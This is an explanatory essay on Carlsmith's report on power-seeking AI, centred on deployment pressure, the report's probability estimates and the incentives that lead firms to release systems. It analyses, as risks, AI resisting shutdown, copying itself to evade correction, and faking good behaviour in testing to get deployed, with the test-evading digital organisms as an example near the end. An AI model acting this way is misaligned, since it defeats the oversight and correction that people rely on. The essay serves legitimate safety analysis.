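# Deployment pressure in Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI

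## The report and its six-step argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, examines one way that artificial intelligence could end in disaster. In this scenario, humans build AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, some of those systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control of its future. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises, assigns a probability to each, and arrives at roughly a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, a figure he later raised above 10%. Part of his argument concerns the decision to release a product. He expects that profit, rivalry and the systems' usefulness will lead some people to deploy dangerous systems even after signs of trouble. "Deployment pressure" is shorthand for those forces, though the phrase isn't his.

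Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder. Its staff page *Joe Carlsmith* listed him as a senior research analyst for "Worldview Investigations". He made a draft public in April 2021 and posted the report to the preprint server arXiv in June 2022. Between those dates he summarised it in a lecture for Harvard Effective Altruism, which he published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. He also wrote a shorter version for an Oxford University Press essay collection and has read that version aloud on his podcast, *Joe Carlsmith Audio*.

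Open Philanthropy, the funder, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Carlsmith was due to start that month at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He works there on Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, according to Forethought's profile, *Joe Carlsmith*. His job is relevant here because Anthropic is one of the firms whose release decisions test his argument.

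Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire for the report's reviewers, gives the report's two aims as stating and evaluating an overall argument and putting rough probabilities on its parts. On this view, even a rough probability is more informative than "plausible" or "significant risk". Someone who thinks the conclusion is wrong can identify the premise that seems wrong and substitute a different probability. Carlsmith also wanted a version of the case that didn't depend on some of the more dramatic assumptions in earlier writing, such as a sudden explosion in AI capability or a single system that takes over the world. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were right.

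### The terms

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if someone tried to switch it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

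AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. An automated chief executive would qualify if it planned a company's long-term strategy better than any human. It could even consist of several narrower programs, with one proposing plans and others forecasting earnings or checking legality, because what matters is what they do together.

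Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Such behaviour can be competent, and he compares it to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. Many AI systems fail without being misaligned in this sense, such as a trading program that has the right objective but loses money because it misjudged a stock.

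Even misaligned behaviour doesn't always involve seeking power. Suppose engineers want an AI system to supply electricity to two towns, but in certain storms it supplies only one because its objectives are flawed. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system isn't resisting anyone. If it hacked into outside computers to improve its calculations, or fought off engineers who tried to disconnect it, that would be misaligned power-seeking, which is what worries Carlsmith. Unlike ordinary damage, which stays where it is while people clean it up, a capable system that seeks power works against the people trying to fix the problem.

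He then separates two standards of safety, with "PS" standing for "power-seeking". A *fully PS-aligned* system would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input, while a *practically PS-aligned* system would not do so on any input it will actually receive. If the grid controller would start hacking only in a once-in-a-thousand-years storm, it is not fully PS-aligned, but it is still practically PS-aligned if no such storm arrives while it is in service. Carlsmith says that practical alignment is ultimately what we care about. But it depends on the world as well as the machine, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to predict or control what the machine will encounter.

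Carlsmith bases the case for expecting power-seeking on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that power helps with almost any objective. A system that plans well in pursuit of a faulty objective will therefore, by default, have reason to acquire power. He illustrates this on a small scale with an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but the agents learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place because controlling them helped them win. The experiment is only suggestive. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple and that nobody was trying to train the behaviour away, and he lists this step of the argument among those where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

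*Deployment* is the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains influence in the real world, as when a company launches a product. The system can have this influence through people who simply follow its instructions. Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, although he knows that real releases often come in stages. For example, OpenAI first gave a limited group access to its language model GPT-3, then offered a service that the company still controlled. A system might also break out of its test environment without anyone deciding to release it, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment.

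*Correction* means noticing that a system is seeking power and stopping it from gaining or keeping that power. This can be easy if, for example, a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. But correction could be very hard once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

### The six premises

All six premises refer to the period up to 2070. In the table below, the middle column gives Carlsmith's probability for each premise, and the last column gives the running product through that row.

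| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned in use than to build ones that would not be, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
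| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and cause, in total, more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises. The 40% on premise 5, for example, is the chance that humanity loses control if power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who thinks APS systems are centuries off could accept that 40% and still put the overall risk near zero.

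Carlsmith multiplies his probabilities for the six premises, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, to get about 5%. The first four give roughly a one-in-seven chance of a trillion-dollar failure by this route, and on his estimates humanity keeps or regains control in most of those cases.

The report covers the first premise only briefly. The 65% that Carlsmith assigns to it is his own forecast, informed by other Open Philanthropy studies. In one of these, Ajeya Cotra extrapolated from the human brain and from machine learning trends, and estimated a more than 65% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070. Carlsmith's 80% for the premise about incentives rests mainly on how useful planning and strategic awareness would be for work that people want done.

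Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering jobs. One is to build a system that won't seek power in the conditions it will meet. The other is to build a system that will seek power, but is useful enough and behaves well enough in testing that some people want to deploy it. The premise fails if the first job is manageable. It also fails if the second is hard, for example because ordinary testing exposes most dangerous systems before anyone is tempted to deploy them. Carlsmith is unsure on both counts, so he gives the premise a probability of 40%.

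Carlsmith is more confident in premise 4 than in premise 3, because if the first three premises hold, developers are probably building tempting and dangerous systems. The trillion dollars of damage in this premise is a total across many systems and incidents, and he puts it at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Damage on that scale still falls far short of ending human control, so he gives premise 5 only 40%. For premise 6, he borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gives this premise 95%, leaving 5% for the chance that a future run by such systems would turn out fairly good.

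### How far to trust the numbers

Carlsmith asks readers to treat these figures as very tentative. His low-end and high-end estimates for the six steps gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he has in mind. The range is so wide because the six probabilities are multiplied together. Giving every step 32% yields about 0.1%, while giving every step 86% yields about 40%, so a less than threefold difference at each step becomes a roughly four-hundredfold difference in the result. Carlsmith also concedes that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market.

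He also has two broader doubts. The whole story seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such detailed visions of the future are generally wrong. The people he talks to most about AI risk also mostly worry about it already, and he expects this has influenced his judgement in ways he can't fully undo.

Critics say that long chains of conditional probabilities invite a "multiple stage fallacy", a label Carlsmith takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They also hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. And the conclusion can come true even if a premise fails. Carlsmith accepts this last point and treats his 5% as a lower bound, because someone might build these systems out of scientific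 curiosity without any strong incentive, or one might escape from testing. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. To address the other two biases, he restated the argument in an appendix with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also wrote versions that ask how likely humanity is to be fine. This check is weak, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones and admits that he had grown used to thinking in six steps. But he fairly objects to dropping the decomposition altogether, since a single overall guess can hide that many separate things must go wrong.

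The 5% is best read as a record of where one careful person's doubts lay in 2021, and many of those doubts concern human choices. No premise is simply that people will deploy dangerous systems, but premise 2 concerns what they will have reason to build, premise 3 depends on what will look attractive to deploy, and premise 4 requires that someone actually deploys such a system. Newcomers are also most likely to balk at this part of the argument, wondering why anyone would deploy a system that will seek power against their wishes. A company that releases an AI system which then turns on its users can expect lawsuits, regulation and lost business, and if the failure is large enough, its executives and their families will be among the victims.

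## The premise on incentives and the numbers attached to it

Carlsmith assigns a probability of 80% to premise 2, which concerns strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems. The premise covers APS systems of every kind, including ones that would never seek power against anyone's wishes, so the 80% is not the probability that companies will recklessly release dangerous AI. For example, a perfectly obedient automated chief executive would be an APS system, and an investor's desire to own one would count in favour of the premise.

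The premise's inconsistent wording adds to the confusion. In his introduction, Carlsmith writes of strong incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but when he assigns the probability near the end of the report, he mentions only building them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses the longer version, while the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses the shorter one. Neither version mentions misalignment, and the difference between them hardly affects the 80% probability, since few people would pay to build a system that nobody planned to use.

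### Where deployment enters the argument

Misaligned systems first appear in premise 3, in the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy". Carlsmith includes systems that might attract buyers because they have deceived their testers, or because they are very useful and their owners overestimate how well they can control them. He also includes cases where owners suspect the danger but deploy the system anyway for fear of losing to a rival. He expects regulation, liability and the threat of personal harm to make uncertain systems less attractive.

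Premise 3 still compares the difficulty of two engineering jobs, so 40% is not the probability that people give in to temptation. Deployment pressure affects the comparison by changing how good a dangerous system has to look. Desperate buyers may find a system attractive enough despite a patchy safety record, but if buyers are cautious, a dangerous system also has to pass demanding tests, which makes it harder to build.

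Premise 4 is the first to require that someone deploys an APS system. The first three premises concern what is feasible, what people have reason to build and which kind of system is easier to make, so all three could be true even if nobody builds an APS system. Premise 4 therefore has to cover the building, the release, the misbehaviour and the trillion dollars of damage.

Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller incidents before a failure of this size, so premise 4 requires that people respond to them inadequately. He still gives it a 65% probability, because he expects the less responsible actors to start using APS systems despite the risk, which puts pressure on everyone else, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. He doesn't go higher mainly because people may respond well to the early incidents, the systems may be too limited to do so much damage, and nearly everyone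 involved has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

These figures set a minimum for the probability of deployment. Premise 4 can't be true unless some misaligned APS system is in use, so Carlsmith is committed to at least a 65% chance of that if the first three premises hold. Without that condition, the minimum is the product of the probabilities for the first four premises, 13.5%. The true figures could be higher, since a company might deploy such a system and catch the problem early. If, for illustration, the chance of deployment given the first three premises were 90%, the 65% would imply about a 72% chance that the damage follows deployment. Carlsmith gives no separate number for recklessness. Premise 4 covers deployment by a company that sincerely relied on misleading test results just as much as deployment by one that overruled its engineers.

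Thorstad does state deployment as a separate claim. His reconstruction of the reasoning behind the argument includes a premise called "Misaligned Deployment", which holds that humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. He points out that this is unsurprising if misalignment can be slight. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten anyone. The claim supports a conclusion about catastrophe only if the misalignment is severe, and he thinks the usual arguments don't establish that. Carlsmith partly avoids this problem by restricting premises 3 and 4 to systems that will seek power on inputs they actually receive. But no single number in his report, including the 80%, is an estimate of Thorstad's claim.

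### What counts as an incentive

Carlsmith uses "incentives" more broadly than an economist might: there can be incentives to make something with a certain property even if nobody wants that property. For example, if people will pay a lot for tables, and the only wood available, or the cheapest, is flammable, he would say that there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much, or more, for fire-resistant ones.

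In this analogy, flammability corresponds to agentic planning and strategic awareness. A customer may only want a good medical researcher or a reliable logistics manager, without caring whether the system understands what it could do with more computing power. If the cheapest way to build the product also produces that understanding, there are incentives, in Carlsmith's sense, to build an APS system. An APS system need not be misaligned, just as a flammable table need not catch fire. Premise 3 covers whether a safe APS system is much harder to build than an unsafe one.

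The broad definition makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, which seems reasonable given its role in the argument. The later premises depend on whether economic forces lead developers to these systems, and those forces can do so even without demand for planning itself.

### Why developers might build systems that plan

Carlsmith gives three arguments for premise 2, and he puts the most weight on usefulness. Selling a product, running a scientific experiment and winning a military campaign all involve choosing actions for their likely results. This is especially true in complicated or unfamiliar situations, where there is little room for trial and error. A system that can't plan this way will be unsuitable for much of the work people want done. Strategic awareness also helps, since a system that advises on business or politics needs to understand how people and institutions gain and use power.

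The argument from usefulness extends beyond robots and systems that act without supervision. A system that only answers questions might do better if it plans which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Carlsmith also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2018 that people want results more than advice, just as they would rather be at their destination without having driven than get good directions to it. Branwen allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of AI agents, but he thought the pressure to adopt them would always exist.

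Human oversight reduces this pressure only partly. A company could combine several narrow programs and leave a person in charge of some of the steps, which might be a valuable check. But as the programs get faster and more sophisticated, the person increasingly slows them down, and the company has a reason to automate those steps too.

Carlsmith also argues that the available techniques may lead developers to build general planners even for tasks that don't require them. Developers have little training data for many useful tasks, so automating each one separately may be less efficient than training a general planner with a broad picture of how the world works, for instance in simulated environments with many competing agents, and then adapting it to particular jobs. Training on large amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system from learning about its own situation.

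Planning might also arise unintentionally. A system trained hard enough to predict text could develop internal planning because planning helps with prediction, and its developers might not be able to tell. A system could also infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to its developers, or several narrow programs could interact in ways that amount to an agent. Carlsmith gives these possibilities less weight, and says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that APS systems aren't uniquely useful for the tasks we care about.

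### Why they might not

There are also good reasons to doubt premise 2, many of which Carlsmith takes from an unpublished document by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Translation and protein classification don't seem to need agentic planning, at least at the level of performance AI had reached by 2021. Specialised systems are often more efficient, as specialised factory workers are, and they have less need for a broad understanding of the world. Buyers might avoid planning systems because of the risks, or because such systems might deserve moral concern. And in 2021 most AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, partly because developers didn't know how to build other kinds, but perhaps also because of something that would continue to shape which systems were in demand.

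Carlsmith is also wary of his own intuitions about which tasks need planning. People tend to assume that a machine will need the same abilities humans use to do a task, and he thinks such predictions have a poor track record. Self-driving cars in 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that someone might have expected them to need. It was also unclear whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, planned ahead in the way its play suggested. A squirrel burying nuts for the winter can also look as if it is planning strategically.

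This worry accounts for most of the 20% probability he assigns to premise 2 being false. In those futures, collections of specialised programs do the work, or neural networks do it without planning in the relevant sense. He expects such systems to be important even if premise 2 is true, but if it is false, they are almost the only kind in use.

The 20% therefore mostly reflects technical doubt. Carlsmith lists fear of the risks among the reasons developers might focus on other systems, but he doesn't mention it when he explains this number. A reader who expects governments or companies to hold back out of caution should mainly lower the probabilities of premises 3 and 4, because people can have strong incentives to build something and still decide not to.

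### How much the total depends on each premise

The table below shows how the results change when some of these premises are treated as certain and the others keep Carlsmith's probabilities. Only the first row is a forecast he made, and the rest are arithmetic based on his numbers.

| Premises treated as certain | Trillion-dollar failure by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 5.1% |
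| 2 | 16.9% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 7.9% |
| 2 and 4 | 26.0% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 12.8% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 65.0% | 24.7% |

Raising a premise to 100% divides the total probability by that premise's old value, so the premises that start lowest can increase the total most. Doing this for premise 2, on incentives, multiplies the risk by only 1.25, compared with 2.5 for premise 3. A reader who thinks Carlsmith badly underestimated commercial pressure, and so raises premises 2 and 4 to 100%, still gets a total just below 10%.

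In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes entering his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's, which gave him a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He then decided that his probability for the claim he numbered (4) was too low, and raised his overall estimate to about 4%. He considered the difference between this and Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

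Holding the other premises fixed is artificial, though. The 40% on premise 3 already assumes that premise 2 is true, so it should stay the same if we learn only that premise 2 is true. But in practice, the evidence that convinces us of premise 2 would also affect the other premises. For example, we might become sure of premise 2 by watching companies make enormous profits from AI agents. Those profits would also make a dangerous agent more attractive to deploy and increase the pressure on cautious firms, which would raise the probabilities of premises 3 and 4. The profits could also pay for better safety work, or give firms a commercial reason to make their agents more reliable, which would lower the probability of premise 3.

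Similarly, if premise 4 became certain because governments and companies had ignored a long series of warnings, we should expect them to handle the trillion-dollar failure badly too, and the 40% on premise 5 would look too low.

Timing also connects the premises. A commenter on the Alignment Forum page for *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5% fails a sanity check for this reason. The commenter thought that if APS systems arrive by 2035, there will have been little time for safety research, capabilities will probably rise quickly, and the chance of catastrophe is about 50%. The commenter put the probability of arrival by 2035 at 60%, but expected Carlsmith to accept at least 10%. Multiplying 10% by 50% already gives 5%, which leaves no risk for the following 35 years. The weak point of the objection is the 50%, which Carlsmith had no need to accept. But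 the objection does show how a single multiplication can hide the difference in risk between early and late arrival.

### The version without a premise on incentives

Carlsmith's appendix gives some evidence of how he connects incentives to deployment. The three-premise version of the argument leaves out premise 2 and goes straight from the feasibility of APS systems to the difficulty of making safe ones. He lowers his probability for the latter premise from 40% to 35%, explaining in a footnote that it no longer assumes strong incentives. He thinks a dangerous system is less likely to be superficially attractive to deploy without them.

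Carlsmith gives strong incentives an 80% chance, and gives the difficulty premise a 40% chance if they exist. Together these contribute 32 percentage points to the premise's overall probability of 35%. The other 3 points must come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives, so the premise has about a 15% chance in those cases, compared with 40% when incentives are strong.

The 15% is very rough. If he rounded from a figure between 33% and 37%, the same calculation would give between 5% and 25%. His numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The six-premise version implies that the final step of the three-premise version should be at least 22.6%, even if there is no risk without strong incentives, yet he gives it 20%. The discrepancy is small given that he rounds to the nearest five per cent, but it is safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on its size. He thinks incentives help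 explain why a dangerous system would look worth deploying, so deployment pressure remains in the argument even when the premise about incentives is dropped.

### Premise 2 and the agents of 2026

By 2026, AI companies were selling products they called agents. These are typically language models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programmer's command line. A coding agent can look for the cause of a fault, change the program, run the tests and try again if they fail. Sales of these products are good evidence that people will pay for something like agentic planning, and they weaken the argument that the systems of 2021 indicated what kinds of AI would be in demand.

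Developers also built these products much as the argument from available techniques described. They trained general models on huge amounts of text, then trained them further to carry out tasks. Carlsmith had imagined that developers might train the planner first and specialise it afterwards, but he also suggested that GPT-3's training might be an early sign of the pattern.

On this evidence, it seems reasonable to put premise 2 somewhat above 80%. But by the arithmetic above, raising it to 100% would add only 1.3 percentage points to the total, and a market for coding agents doesn't make the premise certain, because the premise concerns systems with all three APS properties and a useful product can have only some of them. Thorstad suggests ways to contest the other five premises but not this one, though he raises a doubt about planning that bears on what should count as an APS system.

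Advanced capability is the vaguest of the three properties because, as Carlsmith admits, the tasks that bring significant power will change with society and technology. He deliberately set the threshold low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and authors test for different things. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* pairs it with "situational awareness", which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system could know both and still have little idea what it would gain from more money or computing power. A chatbot that answers questions about power well doesn't qualify as strategically aware unless it uses that knowledge in plans of its own.

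The dispute over agentic planning is more fundamental. Thorstad notes that many arguments that AI will seek power assume we can usefully model AI agents as having goals and optimising for them, which may not be obvious. Carlsmith's looser definition doesn't require an explicit objective or goals that stay the same in all circumstances, and a system can qualify even if it plans only when someone gives it a task. Its behaviour only has to be close enough to planning for us to predict it on that basis.

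A loose definition of planning makes premise 2 easier to accept, because more of the systems people want to buy will meet it. But the looser the definition, the less reason there is to expect that a system that meets it will recognize the value of power and act on it. Carlsmith warns that the argument can slide between weaker and stronger versions of the concept. If today's coding agents count as evidence for premise 2, the same loose definition should also apply when judging, in premises 3 and 4, whether such systems would seek power.

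## Why someone would deploy a system that may seek power

Carlsmith opens his discussion of deployment with an objection to his own argument. A technology that is hard to make safe doesn't have to hurt many people, because people can decline to use it. If engineers had never learned to build planes that reliably stay in the air, people wouldn't fly, especially after the first accidents, so there wouldn't be a steady stream of crashes.

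Something similar should hold for AI products. If developers can't stop a house-cleaning robot from killing the cat, the robot business will probably fail before many cats are killed. Carlsmith expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common, and perhaps too safe, since slightly worse cars could have replaced human drivers sooner. Even GPT-3 fits the pattern. It had learned a good deal of basic medicine, but users had trouble getting that knowledge out because OpenAI had trained it to predict text rather than to help people.

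Companies also lose money when they release dangerous products. Carlsmith's example is Boeing's 737 MAX, whose crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He dates the crashes to 2017, but that is the year the plane entered service. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed outside Addis Ababa in March 2019 (Park and Johnsson 2019), killing 346 people in total. Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing's 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever* attributes $8.6 billion of the direct cost to compensation for customers, $5 billion to unusual production costs and $6.3 billion to higher costs for the 737 MAX programme.

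The Boeing case supports the objection only up to a point, because a penalty deters only companies that expect it, and Boeing did put the plane into service. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the company was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. In a flight simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the software that pushes the plane's nose down, while federal guidelines assume four. The pilot called the condition "catastrophic", and Boeing withheld the result from the regulator. The full bill also took time to emerge, growing from $9.2 billion in December 2019 to $18 billion by the end of January, according to Fortune (2020).

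Carlsmith accepts the objection for systems whose misbehaviour makes them obviously useless. The remaining concern is the superficially attractive systems of premise 3, which behave well while their owners are checking them.

### Weighing a release

An input might first trigger power-seeking in an AI system in the laboratory, or only after deployment. It is usually better for this to happen in the laboratory, because developers have more control there and will deliberately try to provoke power-seeking in some of their tests. But as a system gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions, it should make fewer of the mistakes that would get it caught. A system could also behave well throughout testing, without deception, and then seek power later because deployment gives it new opportunities and abilities. So a developer may have to decide whether to deploy a system that has shown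 no power-seeking in testing but will seek power later.

Carlsmith divides the decision to deploy a system that may seek power into what the decision-makers believe about the system and what they think they would gain or lose in each case. The table below lists the gains and losses in his model.

| | If the system won't seek power | If it will |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of deployment | Profit, power, solving social problems, prestige, the excitement of discovery, keeping up with a competitor or getting there first | Some of the same profit and usefulness, at least in the short term |
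| Costs of deployment | Not discussed | Lost sales, legal and regulatory penalties, damage to reputation, harm to the decision-makers and their families, harm to society |

The top right cell is easy to overlook. A developer who fully expects a system to seek power may still deploy it to profit in the meantime, or because they think the power-seeking will be rare, small or easy to contain.

Carlsmith gives no equation, but the model amounts to an expected-value calculation. Let p be the probability the decision-makers assign to the system's seeking power, and let A be the benefit if it doesn't. If it does, let B be the benefit and C the cost. The value of deploying is then

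(1 − p) × A + p × (B − C),

and the decision-makers deploy if this is higher than the value of their best alternative, such as more testing, retraining the system or scrapping the project.

The decision-makers' estimate of p depends on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are, and how closely the tests resemble real use. It also depends on whether the system is deceiving them, whether they have seen such problems before, and how well they reason in general. In the cases Carlsmith cares about, the system will in fact seek power, but they may think this very unlikely.

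Carlsmith calls this a toy model, since real organisations contain people who disagree and may not write down expected values. One of his reviewers, Neel Nanda, objected to the cost-benefit framing itself. Still, the model helps distinguish several ways of reaching the same bad decision. A company can underestimate p, as Boeing did when it made faulty assumptions about its software. It can estimate p correctly but leave out most of C, because other people will bear it. Or it can count everything and still deploy, because a competitor has made waiting look worse.

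Carlsmith considers four factors especially important: externalities and competition, the number of actors, how usefulness limits which systems people deploy, and deception.

### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. Carlsmith compares the externalities of AI deployment to those of carbon emissions, where emitters don't bear all the harm they cause.

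In an invented example, a firm can gain $5 billion by deploying an AI system, with a 1% risk of an accident. The accident would cost the firm $100 billion and society as a whole, including the firm, $2 trillion. The firm's expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it expects a net gain of $4 billion and deploys the system. Society's expected loss is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion. Society should refuse unless the system benefits other people by at least $15 billion.

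The firm could choose to deploy without being mistaken about anything. Given what it stands to lose, it would accept any risk up to 5%, but if its $5 billion gain is the only benefit, society shouldn't accept more than 0.25%. Better testing doesn't close that gap if it only gives the firm a more precise estimate of the 1% risk.

The obvious remedy is to make the firm pay for more of the loss, but few firms could pay enough for this to work. In this example, the firm would stop wanting to deploy once its own share of the loss rose above $500 billion. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Carlsmith cites on competition, point out that if a company's ability to pay caps its losses, we might expect it to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. A firm worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, even if a court orders it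 to pay more.

Compulsory insurance might help, because the insurer would have its own money at stake and could insist on precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this case for frontier AI, but warns that the results depend heavily on the liability rules and the design of the requirement. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers set up a jointly owned insurer and use it to police each other. However, some losses are too big for any insurer to cover.

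Most carbon emitters suffer little from their own emissions, at least not soon, but an executive who releases a sufficiently dangerous AI system could die because of it. Carlsmith takes this reason for caution seriously but doesn't think it is decisive. Any single release may add only slightly to the danger, and many people have risked their lives for power, glory, military victory or scientific discovery. He thinks some would knowingly accept a real risk of their own death, though probably not an overwhelming one, if the reward were large enough.

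### A hundred small risks

Once one developer can build APS systems, others will probably follow unless someone prevents it. The more developers can build them, the more likely it is that at least one is overconfident, reckless or out of reach of the usual laws.

Small risks also add up across companies. Suppose 100 companies each deploy a system with a 1% chance of a serious failure, and the failures are independent. The chance that none of the systems fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance of at least one serious failure, even though each company can truthfully say that its own system has only a 1% chance of one.

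This result depends on the systems failing independently. If all 100 companies use copies of one model, and a single hidden flaw would make every copy fail, the chance of any failure is only 1%, but a failure would involve all 100 systems. If they use ten different models, with ten copies of each, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%, and any failure would involve at least ten systems.

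In all of these cases, the expected number of failures is one. Correlation makes it more likely that there are no failures, and also that there are many at once. When failures are independent, the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million, and people may be able to learn from one failure before the next. Whether they would is the question of warning shots. For systems that could overwhelm our attempts to stop them, a hundred simultaneous failures might be much worse than a hundred separate ones.

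Carlsmith gives the difficulty of alignment as one source of correlation. If safe systems are easy to build, nearly all developers will build safe ones, and the number of developers won't matter much. But if safety takes unusual care, the outcome may depend on the least careful developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this a "unilateralist's curse", in which any member of a group can act alone, so the least cautious one decides for everybody. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count is weak evidence of how many could build an APS system, but the survey suggests that attitudes to the risk vary widely.

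Honest mistakes can also lead to deployment. If many developers estimate the danger of similar systems, those who underestimate it most will tend to be the ones who deploy. Carlsmith compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

### Usefulness and the engineered chimpanzees

Nobody will buy an AI system that can't understand what they want, follow instructions sensibly or check when it is unsure, and even a reckless company will test for these abilities at length. This rules out many misaligned systems. But the systems that pass will have proved useful, and Carlsmith thinks their usefulness is one of the main reasons to expect people to deploy dangerous ones.

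Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to illustrate how a system's usefulness could tempt people to deploy it. Scientists engineer chimpanzees that are much more intelligent than humans, confine them to a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving intellectual problems. With the right rewards, the chimpanzees will design vaccines, invent clean energy technology, find cures for cancer and plan military campaigns. They don't care about helping humans, though, and would take power for themselves if that got them more food and entertainment.

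Carlsmith then imagines a pandemic in which everyone knows that the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. He expects strong pressure to let them. Other people would want their help to win a Senate race, make a billion dollars or defeat a rival army, and anyone who refused to use the chimpanzees would lose to a competitor who used them. The chimpanzees might cooperate at first, but as more people relied on them, they would meet situations in which seizing power served their goals better than cooperating.

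Carlsmith also counts influence through people as deployment, so manufacturing a vaccine the chimpanzees designed would already be a form of deployment, even if the scientists kept them locked up. The scientists may be able to check one vaccine design, but it would be far harder to check thousands of pieces of advice on war, business and politics from advisers much cleverer than they are.

The thought experiment shows that the pressure to deploy needn't come from greed. If a system really could cure cancer, every month of extra testing would lead to more deaths, and the people arguing for release would have a good point. They might also find it easy to dismiss the danger as science fiction. The thought experiment isn't evidence about how likely AI systems are to be misaligned, because Carlsmith stipulates that the chimpanzees would seize power.

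### Systems that behave well in order to pass

Good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence if the system has a reason to fake it. Deployment gives a system more influence, so a system with unintended long-term objectives may behave well in order to get deployed. Carlsmith suggests that such a system might even appeal to our moral concern for AI systems, and would have reason to do so whether or not the concern was justified.

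Carlsmith cites an example from a simulation of evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from replicating faster, so he had the program test each mutant in isolation and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed. Carlsmith is worried about systems that understand they are being tested, but the example suggests that selection alone can produce this kind of behaviour, because nothing in the simulation understood what a test was.

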